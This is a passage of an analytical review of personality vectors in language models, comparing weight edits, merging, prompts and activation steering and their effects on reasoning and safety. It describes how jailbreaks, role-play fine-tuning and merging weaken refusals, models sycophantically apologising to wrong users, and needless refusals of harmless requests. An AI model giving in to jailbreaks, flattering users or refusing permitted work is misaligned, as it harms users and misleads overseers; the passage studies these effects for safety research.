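This is weak evidence, because a tiny change in a model's internal signal can change its answer. The model scores each candidate for the next token by multiplying its last internal signal by that token's vector, then chooses the token with the highest score. Suppose the signal is (10, 0.1), the vector for "7" is (1, 1), and the vector for "8" is (1, −1). Then "7" scores 10.1 and "8" scores 9.9. If an edit changes the signal to (10, −0.1), the scores swap and the model chooses "8", even though the two signals have a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

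The comparison also seems to cover the signals while the models read a given text, but arithmetic mistakes mostly happen later, as a model writes out its solution and each line depends on the ones before. The comparison used the fine-tuned models, which is equivalent to adding a single vector at α = 1, so it provides no evidence about stronger edits or mixtures.

Accuracy on GSM8K would directly measure any loss of reasoning ability. The benchmark has 1,319 test problems, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and comparing two models on the same problems usually reduces the uncertainty further. Testing each vector at each coefficient would show which traits impair reasoning and at what strength.

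The GSM8K scores in *Persona Cartography* are better evidence for the same starting model, though they concern different vectors. But *Persona Cartography* lists GSM8K among its multiple-choice tests. If the models only had to choose from a set of answers, the scores could fail to reflect errors in longer reasoning.

### Long tasks, tools and reasoning models

Small losses matter more in long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and each one must succeed, a model that gets 99.5% of steps right completes the task 78% of the time, while one that gets 99% right completes it 61% of the time. The half-point difference in per-step accuracy would be within the margin of error of the GSM8K test just described.

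Using tools creates a different risk, because programs usually need commands in an exact format. A cheerful opening remark that does little harm in a chat could make a command fail. A less conscientious model might also send a correct command but never check the result.

The main personality tests don't cover multi-step tasks. AlpacaEval consists of separate instructions. The *Persona Cartography* team held conversations of up to 15 turns, but used them to track openness and coherence, without a task to complete. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* includes GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that can require several steps and tools such as a web browser. It reports clear trade-offs between ways of giving a model a personality, with minimal loss of ability when the trait comes from examples in the prompt. But its models have only about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Models that small probably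 fail most GAIA tasks before they are edited, so a loss would be hard to detect.

The Qwen team switched off extended reasoning for its steering tests, so they don't show how a vector affects a model that reasons at length before answering. Such a model might notice and correct the careless mistakes that a vector introduces, or the vector might make the reasoning itself shorter and less careful. The largest model in *Persona Cartography* has 32 billion parameters and was tested for ability only on MMLU, so its good result is weak evidence of how well a much larger model would handle a long task.

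## How do personality vectors change refusals and other safety behaviour?

A personality vector can change which requests a model refuses, even if the researchers only meant to change a trait. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lowering agreeableness made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, while raising it made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Training a model to play a character also often weakens its refusals, and how much depends on the character and the training data.

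### Two errors to measure together

A model can wrongly comply with a harmful request or wrongly refuse a harmless one. A model that refuses everything never makes the first error, so a fall in harmful compliance is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model also refuses harmless requests.

Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses if the score is above a threshold of 1. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The table shows what happens if an edit moves the threshold or changes how well the scores separate the two groups.

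| Model | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 16% |
| Lower threshold (0.5) | 7% | 31% |
| Better separation (harmful average 3, threshold 1.5) | 7% | 7% |
| Worse separation (harmful average 1, threshold 0.5) | 31% | 31% |

The second and third models refuse harmful requests equally well, but only the third is an improvement for ordinary users. If 10 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, lowering the threshold prevents about one more harmful answer but causes about 1,500 more needless refusals.

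Personas can also make models more likely both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found this early in long conversations, when it compared models with assigned personas to ordinary models. A change in the refusal threshold can't produce both effects. As the conversations went on, the models with personas refused more of the harmful requests, becoming more like the ordinary models in this respect. In conversations about the persona itself, they also refused more harmless requests over time.

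### Agreeableness and conscientiousness

*Persona Cartography* found that, contrary to what one might expect, reducing agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model comply with more of the requests in CoCoNot, a test set of requests that a model should turn down.

This is probably because the team's definition of agreeableness combines trust and compliance with altruism and concern for others. Someone who lacks concern for others has less reason to refuse a harmful request, even if they are less eager to please. Separate adapters for altruism and compliance could show which quality matters. This seems feasible, since the team has already written a constitution for self-efficacy, one facet of conscientiousness.

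The second test used WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusal training, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction. Raising agreeableness made Llama comply with fewer harmful prompts but refuse more harmless ones, much like the lower threshold in the table. Raising conscientiousness changed compliance with harmful prompts only slightly and had almost no effect on needless refusals. No single adapter reduced compliance with harmful prompts while keeping needless refusals low.

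The agreeableness and conscientiousness amplifiers worked better together than alone. In a larger test on WildJailbreak, the combination reduced harmful compliance with little increase in needless refusals. The researchers call this their most important result on jailbreaks.

It is unclear why the combination refuses fewer harmless prompts than the agreeableness amplifier alone. Conscientiousness hardly changed that rate by itself, so the two rates should be about the same if the effects simply added. Perhaps conscientiousness helps the model check whether a suspicious-looking prompt is really harmful. A simpler explanation is that the agreeableness amplifier may have been weaker in the combination, since the team scaled the adapters when combining them. A weaker amplifier might, by itself, keep most of the reduction in harmful answers and cause few needless refusals. Testing it alone, at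 the strength used in the combination, would show what conscientiousness adds.

The team also chose these two traits after seeing how each adapter performed on WildJailbreak, so a different set of prompts would test the combination more fairly. So would a second model, because the refusal experiments used only Llama.

### Frustration

Earlier researchers had found that Google's Gemma-3-27B gives increasingly frustrated and desperate replies when it can't solve a problem. *Persona Cartography* repeated their test with eight-turn conversations about impossible problems. A judge model scored the frustration in each reply, and the paper reports the average score and the share of replies scoring above 5. The neuroticism amplifier raised frustration and the suppressor lowered it.

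These opposite effects are good evidence that the trait affects frustration, because a side effect common to all the adapters would push frustration the same way in both cases. But the control adapter also changed frustration, so the exact size of the trait's effect is uncertain.

A calmer reply isn't necessarily better. In one frustrated reply, Gemma wrote pleas for help in capital letters, but it also wrote "The Puzzle is Flawed!!!!", which was correct, because the puzzle was impossible. A calm model might instead give a false solution. A useful follow-up would count how often each version states that the problem can't be solved.

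### Wrongful apologies and the control adapter

The control adapter is a bigger problem in a test of sycophancy. A user wrongly objected to something Llama had said, and the researchers counted how often the model apologized. The agreeableness amplifier raised this rate, but the control adapter, which they had trained to leave all five traits unchanged, raised it almost as much.

Suppose the unmodified model apologizes needlessly 20% of the time, the control 38% and the amplifier 40%. The amplifier's rate is 20 percentage points higher than the unmodified model's, but only 2 points higher than the control's. Most of the increase might then come from the training procedure, so it would be wrong to say that agreeableness had doubled the rate of needless apologies.

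But the smaller figure may be wrong too. If the control has an apologetic manner that the amplifier lacks, subtracting the control's effect removes too much. Using several controls with different neutral instructions would help. Comparing the amplifier with the suppressor would also help, because any effect they share would cancel out.

The same doubt applies less strongly to the refusal results. Lower agreeableness raised harmful compliance on CoCoNot, and higher agreeableness lowered it on WildJailbreak. A side effect that always moved Llama's compliance in the same direction couldn't explain both. But the two tests use different prompts, so running both adapters and the control on each test would be more convincing.

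### Safety loss from training a character

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on two ordinary instruction datasets raised the rate of harmful answers. Role-play fine-tuning has a similar effect. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 versions of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different character. On average, the models refused 74.8% of harmful requests, down from 98.5% before this training.

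The drop in refusals depended heavily on the character. A model playing Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and one playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The models playing Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%. Fine-tuning on a villain's dialogue evidently reduces refusals more than fine-tuning on a scientist's, but even a benign character's dialogue seems to reduce them somewhat.

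Zhao and colleagues developed a method, SaRFT, that reduces the loss during training. It first looks for risky examples. Let $p_{\text{role}}(y)$ be the probability of a training reply $y$ when the original model has a description of the character in its prompt, and $p_{\text{unsafe}}(y)$ the probability when the prompt also encourages unsafe behaviour. The method marks the reply as risky if

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}(y)>p_{\text{role}}(y).$$

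The model then trains on all the examples, with a penalty for changing the original model's word probabilities on the risky ones. The next table gives refusal rates averaged over ten characters.

| Model | Test | Original | Ordinary role-play training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Plain harmful requests | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Jailbreaks | 78.8% | 46.1% | 62.5% |
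| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain harmful requests | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks | 45.6% | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain harmful requests | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jailbreaks | 30.4% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the loss on plain requests in all three models, and the models played their characters about as well as after ordinary training. Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty rather than the choice of examples. With the penalty applied to a random set of the same size, LLaMA refused 82.9% of plain harmful requests, 10 points more than after ordinary training. Choosing the risky examples added another 4 points.

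Qwen and Gemma resisted jailbreaks slightly better after ordinary role-play training. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models had become worse at reading the ciphers and code that some jailbreaks use to hide a request. If so, part of the apparent gain in safety comes from a loss of ability.

A friendly character can also be a safety risk. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained LoRA adapters on several sets of empathetic conversations, each with 1,431 examples. They tested each model on 300 harmful prompts. The table shows how often the prompts succeeded, so lower is better.

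| Training conversations | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| ESConv (emotional support) | 55% | 44% | 41% | 85% |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% |

In the last row, low agreeableness describes the users in the training conversations, not the assistant, so the result is not the reverse of the CoCoNot result. An assistant trained to answer hostile or sceptical users can learn to stay friendly without giving in. The choice of low agreeableness came from a pilot on Llama with the same 300 prompts, so Llama's large improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The improvements for Qwen and SmolLM3 are small enough to be due to chance.

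A second experiment is more informative because all its versions started from the same conversations. Rewriting only the assistant's replies to be warmer made harmful prompts succeed more often in two of the four models. Making the users less agreeable and the replies both warm and calming made harmful prompts succeed less often in all four, and the models still sounded warmer than before training. Making only the users less agreeable kept much of this safety benefit but did not make the models warmer.

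Warmth training and the agreeableness amplifier had different effects on safety, although both should make a model kinder. The amplifier's training instructions included altruism, and it learned from contrasts between agreeable and disagreeable replies. Ordinary empathetic conversations mostly show an assistant validating what people say and contain few kind refusals. A trait's name is a poor guide to how a vector affects refusals if its training examples teach different habits.

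Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Cheung and Yang report a test on harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, so some of the safer models may just refuse more often. In one of Cheung and Yang's examples, the safer model responds to a request for violent instructions by claiming not to understand it. That prevents harm, but it would be annoying if the model responded to harmless questions the same way.

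Counting refusals can also make a safe model look unsafe. One of Cheung and Yang's tests treats any reply without signs of refusal as harmful. In a test with 1,100 jailbreak attempts, reported in Anthropic's *assistant axis*, pushing models towards their usual assistant character reduced harmful answers. Some replies were outright refusals, while others discussed the topic safely and constructively. A test that counts only refusals as safe would label the second kind harmful.

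Character training might also help defend against jailbreaks. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a safety-minded role into the model's weights, partly because earlier studies found that prompting a model with a positive persona gave only limited protection. Given the wrongful apologies, it seems worth testing such a role for side effects as well as for resistance to jailbreaks.

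### Merging and refusals

Song and Zheng list safety alignment among the uses of model merging, but merging with a less safe model can also weaken refusals. Averaging two models' weights roughly averages their scores, as in the earlier example about closing a city centre to cars. Here the score is the log-odds of a refusal, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of refusing and the probability of complying. Suppose the log-odds are 4 in a safe model and −2 in a less safe one. The safe model then refuses 98% of the time, the less safe one 12%, and an equal merge of the two about 73%. Merging three such safe models with one less safe one gives a rate of about 92%, so one less safe model can reduce refusals even when safe models outnumber it.

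The effect on refusals also depends on whether the recipient model or its parent received the safety training. Sun and colleagues' merging formula weakens the recipient's own training but not its parent's. Refusals learned by the parent should mostly survive, but any extra safety training in the recipient could lose some of its effect. Sun and colleagues' tests of the merged models don't show whether refusals changed.

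One way to protect refusals is to remove the part of a personality vector that works against them. If $v$ is a harmlessness vector and $\varphi$ a personality vector with $\varphi\cdot v<0$, the corrected vector is

$$\varphi'=\varphi-\frac{\varphi\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v.$$

For $v=(0,1)$ and $\varphi=(0.8,-0.3)$, this gives $(0.8, 0)$. The correction leaves the rest of the personality vector unchanged, but it is only as good as $v$. Vectors at right angles in weight space can still affect the same behaviour. The correction could also remove part of the trait if lower agreeableness and weaker refusals share a cause.

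Another option is to protect refusals while training the vector, as SaRFT does, so that less harm carries over into a merge. Older methods that weren't designed for role-play helped less. SPPFT, a 2024 method that restricts changes to the parameters most important for safety, raised LLaMA's refusals of plain harmful requests only from 73.0% to 78.1%.

A merged model needs its own test for both complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, whatever the merging method. Adding safety vectors can cause needless refusals, as Liang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning vectors did.

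### Misuse

Adapters could make a model less safe as well as safer. *Persona Cartography* acknowledges that its adapters could help with jailbreaks and increase sycophancy. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about prompts, which malicious users could write to bring out manipulative or callous personalities.

The team replies that its adapters give attackers almost nothing new, because the adapters work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune directly for harmful behaviour. The team thinks the benefits, such as limiting unwanted changes of character, outweigh this small risk.

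This argument is reasonable for skilled attackers who already have the weights. It is weaker for people who wouldn't train a model themselves but would download a finished adapter, although adapters made for harmful purposes would probably serve them better than one for a Big Five trait. The argument doesn't cover a company that keeps its model's weights private but lets customers adjust the model's personality, because those customers would gain a new kind of control.

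It also leaves out accidents, which may be the more common problem. Someone who wants a blunter assistant might reduce its agreeableness and weaken its refusals without meaning to. A company offering such a setting should measure harmful compliance and needless refusals across the range it allows, including combinations of traits, and withhold the settings that fail.

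## Is editing weights better than prompting or steering activations?

Editing weights isn't clearly better than prompting or steering activations. In direct comparisons, prompts set several traits at once more reliably than merged vectors do, and activation steering controls single traits about as well as fine-tuning does. The effects of weight edits may persist better than those of a prompt in long conversations, but the evidence for this is limited.

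### Five traits at once

Sun and colleagues compared their merged models with two kinds of prompt and with NPTI, a method that controls individual neurons. The short prompt told the model to imagine being a person described by five adjectives for each trait, with "very", "a bit" or no modifier to set the strength. The long prompt used descriptions of each trait written by ChatGPT. NPTI finds neurons whose activity is associated with a trait, raises their activity, and suppresses the neurons associated with the opposite trait.

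The table gives the correlation between requested and measured strength, averaged over the five traits. The merging row gives the result for the best merging method in each column.

| Method | Llama, interviews | Llama, word counts | Qwen, interviews | Qwen, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |
| Long prompt | 0.888 | 0.194 | 0.922 | 0.186 |
| Merging | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.248 |
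| Neuron control | 0.429 | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.231 |

Both prompts did far better than merging in the interviews. On Llama's word counts, merging's average correlation was only 0.015 higher than the short prompt's. With about a hundred models per method, the average of five correlations near 0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so this difference could easily be due to chance. On Qwen, the short prompt did better than merging on word counts as well as in the interviews.

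In both models, the long prompt did better than the short one in the interviews but worse on word counts. This suggests that interview scores partly reflect how well a model repeats its instructions. A model that has read that it is outgoing can easily say so when asked, whereas a merged model has no description to repeat.

The merges were also at a disadvantage, because the prompts could specify a "very" strong trait, while the limit on total strength kept the merging coefficients at 0.4 or below. But that limit is itself a drawback of merging.

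A high correlation here doesn't prove that a method can set the degree of a trait. Suppose the words "very" and "a bit" have no effect, so a model gets one score whenever it is asked for a high level of a trait and a lower score whenever it is asked for a low level. If the requests are coded as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is still 0.93. When Chen and Pan asked for exact percentages of a single trait, a scaled weight vector did better than prompts. So prompts seem good at making several traits high or low as requested, but weight vectors seem better for setting the degree of a single trait.

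Neuron control had the lowest interview correlations overall, and its results varied widely between traits. On Llama, its correlation for openness was 0.729, the second highest in the table after the long prompt's 0.735, but its correlation for neuroticism was −0.065. When only one trait was adjusted at a time, it also covered a much narrower range of agreeableness than weight vectors did.

### PERSONA and single traits

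The strongest case for activation steering comes from PERSONA, which Feng and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It makes a vector for each end of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary":

1. A large language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and 40 questions likely to bring the trait out.
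2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while the program records its internal signals.
3. The average signal under the discouraging prompts, subtracted from the average under the encouraging ones, gives the vector $v$.
4. To steer the model, the program replaces the signal $h$ at one chosen layer with $h+\alpha v$.

Feng and colleagues compared this with other methods in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per trait. They add the scores for the high and low versions of each trait, so the maximum is apparently 10. If the low version is scored in reverse, a model that ignores all steering gets 6.

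| Method | All five traits | Openness | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (rank-8 LoRA) | 9.61 | 9.66 | 9.60 |
| PERSONA | 9.60 | 9.81 | 9.55 |
| Neuron control | 9.43 | 8.50 | 9.67 |
| Long prompt | 9.43 | 9.21 | 9.48 |
| One-adjective prompt | 8.39 | 6.31 | 8.91 |
| Earlier activation steering (ActAdd) | 8.20 | 8.52 | 8.14 |

Fine-tuning here is equivalent to adding a weight vector at α = 1, so this is close to a direct test of weights against activations, and the result is a tie. Feng and colleagues call fine-tuning the upper bound, but PERSONA beat it on three of the five traits. Most of the scores are so close to 10 that the test can hardly separate the better methods. It also measures only how far each method can push one trait, so we learn little from it about intermediate strengths or mixtures.

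The table also shows how much the details of a method matter. Two forms of activation steering differ by 1.4 points, and two prompts by about one point. Neuron control scored 9.64 for agreeableness, although Sun and colleagues could barely change that trait when they used it. Its inventors also created PersonalityBench, which may help it on that benchmark, or Sun and colleagues may have used a weaker version.

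PERSONA's vectors can be scaled much like weight vectors. For most traits, the coefficient and the questionnaire score correlated above 0.9, as Sun and colleagues also found for weights. Subtraction worked better than it did in their work. Adding "outgoing" and subtracting "solitary" raised extraversion more than adding "outgoing" alone.

Some traits were harder to steer than others. As α went from −1 to 2, a judge's score for "outgoing" rose from 23 to 98 out of 100, but the score for "self-interested" rose only from 5 to 21. Feng and colleagues think safety training is the reason. Fine-tuning may shift such traits more easily, since Sun and colleagues' low-agreeableness model scored 1.33 out of 5. But PERSONA scored 9.69 for agreeableness on PersonalityBench, so the difficulty may depend on the model or the test.

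PERSONA can also change the character during a conversation. Before each reply, the model predicts how far each trait should move, from −2 to +2, and the program adds the matching vectors. A food-truck owner who starts out calm can then sound overwhelmed when customers pile up. Judged on 800 such scenes, the steered replies beat the same model's unsteered replies 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. The comparison doesn't include weight edits, which a program could also adjust by rescaling an adapter before each reply.

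Feng and colleagues report that this adaptive steering barely changed accuracy on MMLU. But the model set the coefficients near zero for those questions, so we learn little from this result about how much strong steering reduces accuracy.

### Steering vectors interfere too

Combining traits is also a problem when steering activations. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at once. For each trait, they trained a simple classifier to tell high-trait from low-trait text using the model's activations, then used the classifier's weights as a steering vector at that trait's own layer.

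A vector added at layer 10 changes the signals that reach layer 15, so if the classifier at layer 15 was trained only on unsteered signals, its direction may no longer fit. Hoppe and colleagues therefore trained the vectors in sequence, fitting each new classifier to a mixture of ordinary signals and signals that the earlier vectors had shifted by random amounts.

| Setting | Extraversion (aim: up) | Neuroticism (aim: up) | Agreeableness (aim: down) | Perplexity |
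|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Vectors at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The separately trained vectors nearly tripled perplexity and hardly changed the traits. Training the vectors in sequence worked much better, but perplexity still rose by 46%, just under the 50% limit the researchers set. They also expect the safe strength of each vector to fall as users add more traits, as happens with weight vectors.

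Feng and colleagues had more success with plain addition. This may be because they add all the vectors at a single layer, so none disturbs the input another depends on. Another possible reason is that their published example of addition combines only two traits, outgoing and compassionate.

Hoppe and colleagues also compared their method with a model trained by DPO, whose personality scores were almost the same as the unmodified model's. This is poor evidence against weight editing, because the DPO model was probably badly trained. The adapters in *Persona Cartography*, whose training also starts with DPO, all shifted their target traits. The sequential idea might even help with weight editing, since a trainer could fit each new adapter to a model that already carries the earlier ones at random strengths.

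### A comparison with equal training

Fine-tuning fits millions of numbers to thousands of examples, while a PERSONA vector is a single list of a few thousand averages. If a weight edit does better, the reason may be the extra training or the extra numbers rather than the change to the weights.

Steering activations and editing weights are also similar mathematically. Adding the same $\alpha v$ to every signal at a layer is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that some layers add to their output. A rank-1 adapter also shifts a matrix's output along one fixed direction, but by an amount that depends on the input.

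An AI agent compared weight editing with activation steering on the same training budget. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days to write a paper on the question behind *Persona Cartography*. The agent studied five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. It trained the activation steering method late in the project, and the result overturned its main claim. David Africa, a co-author of *Persona Cartography* who reviewed the agent's paper, wrote that with capacity matched, "weight space isn't better over activation space".

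Africa had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of weight editing, but he also rejected the paper, scoring it 2 out of 6. The paper's main measure was the share of a model's words that appeared on a list for each trait. A model trained on formal text will use formal words whether or not its character has changed more broadly, so this crude measure could miss a real difference between the methods. The finding is a reason to repeat the comparison with better tests. Until someone does, there is no good evidence that weight edits have an advantage once training is equal.

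### Long conversations

A model's character can drift as a conversation goes on. *Persona Cartography* compared three ways of lowering openness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 15 turns: a system prompt, a LoRA adapter and activation capping. Capping limits how far the model's internal signals can move along one direction, here the one that separates the usual assistant from other characters. The researchers chose openness because they guessed it reflects a model's willingness to role-play.

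The system prompt lowered openness at first, but the score then drifted back to the unmodified model's level. With the adapter or capping, openness stayed low throughout. Replies with the adapter also scored slightly higher for coherence than those with capping.

The difference may arise because a system prompt is a fixed amount of text in a growing conversation, while an adapter affects the processing of every token. However, each setting had only 20 conversations (two runs of ten), and the researchers didn't match the strengths of the three methods. A mild instruction may fade when a forceful one would not. Repeating the instruction every few turns might also help, though it would add text. The test covered one trait, in one direction, so it doesn't show that adapters hold every trait steady.

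### Do the methods reach the same thing inside the model?

If prompts, steering vectors and weight edits all act on the same internal representation of a trait, we should expect them to have similar strengths and side effects. Sun and colleagues reported high cosines between prompted and fine-tuned models, but these don't show whether the methods act on the same representation, because they compare whole signals rather than the changes each method makes. Suppose the unmodified model's signal is (10, 0), a prompt changes it to (10, 1) and fine-tuning changes it to (10, −1). The two changes are exact opposites, but the resulting signals have a cosine of 0.98.

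*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* compares how prompts change activations with how adapters change weights. Each of the 134 traits has a position in activation space, given by the shift its description causes when used as a prompt, and a position in weight space, given by its adapter. The team reduced both sets of positions to five factors and rotated one set to fit the other as closely as possible. The fit explained 74% of the variation in the traits' positions, compared with 4% after shuffling the traits. The two sets correlated at 0.92 on the Warmth factor and at 0.81 to 0.83 on the other four.

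Traits that are close together in the weights are therefore usually close together in the activations too. Wording shared by the prompts and the training data may again explain part of this agreement. The draft proposes a stronger test that uses independently written descriptions and new questions.

The match between weights and activations is also incomplete. The team had found a large empty region among the adapters, about 55 degrees from the nearest one, and wondered whether it was an unnamed disposition. The corresponding point in activation space was no more isolated than a control point made by shuffling the coordinates (47.8 versus 47.7 degrees from the nearest trait).

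Prompts and adapters moved the signals about equally far overall, with a median ratio of 1.01, but adapters moved them less far in the trait's own direction. More of the adapters' effect went in other directions, which may reflect the first-person manner and other habits that training adds. The difference could also be an artefact, because the team seems to have defined the trait's direction using the prompted signals, which favours the prompt.

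### Cost and reversibility

| Method | Preparing a trait | Extra work for each reply | Access needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write the text | Process the added text | Text input only | Delete the text |
| Activation vector | Generate and compare sample replies | Add a vector at the chosen layer | Internal signals | Stop adding it |
| Separate adapter | Fine-tune | A few small multiplications per layer | Weights | Detach it |
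| Merged weight edit | Fine-tune | None | Weights | Subtract it or reload the original |

Activation vectors need no training, but making them takes some computing. To map traits in activation space, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from 240 traits and, for each one, generated 2,400 replies that encouraged it and 2,400 that discouraged it. Sun and colleagues needed less than an hour of fine-tuning for each weight vector. Both methods take little computing for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the work is done only once per trait. PERSONA's adaptive version also runs the model an extra time before each reply to choose the coefficients.

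Merging makes most sense when many people use the same character, because the edited model runs as fast as the original. It wastes storage when each user wants a different one. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so a thousand merged characters would fill 16 terabytes. Separate adapters, steering vectors and prompts can share one copy of the model.

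In theory, subtracting a merged vector restores the original weights exactly, but 16-bit numbers keep only a few significant digits, so rounding can leave small errors. Keeping a copy of the original weights avoids this. Users of a closed model that accepts only text can't edit its weights or steer its activations, so they have to rely on prompts unless the company offers its own controls.
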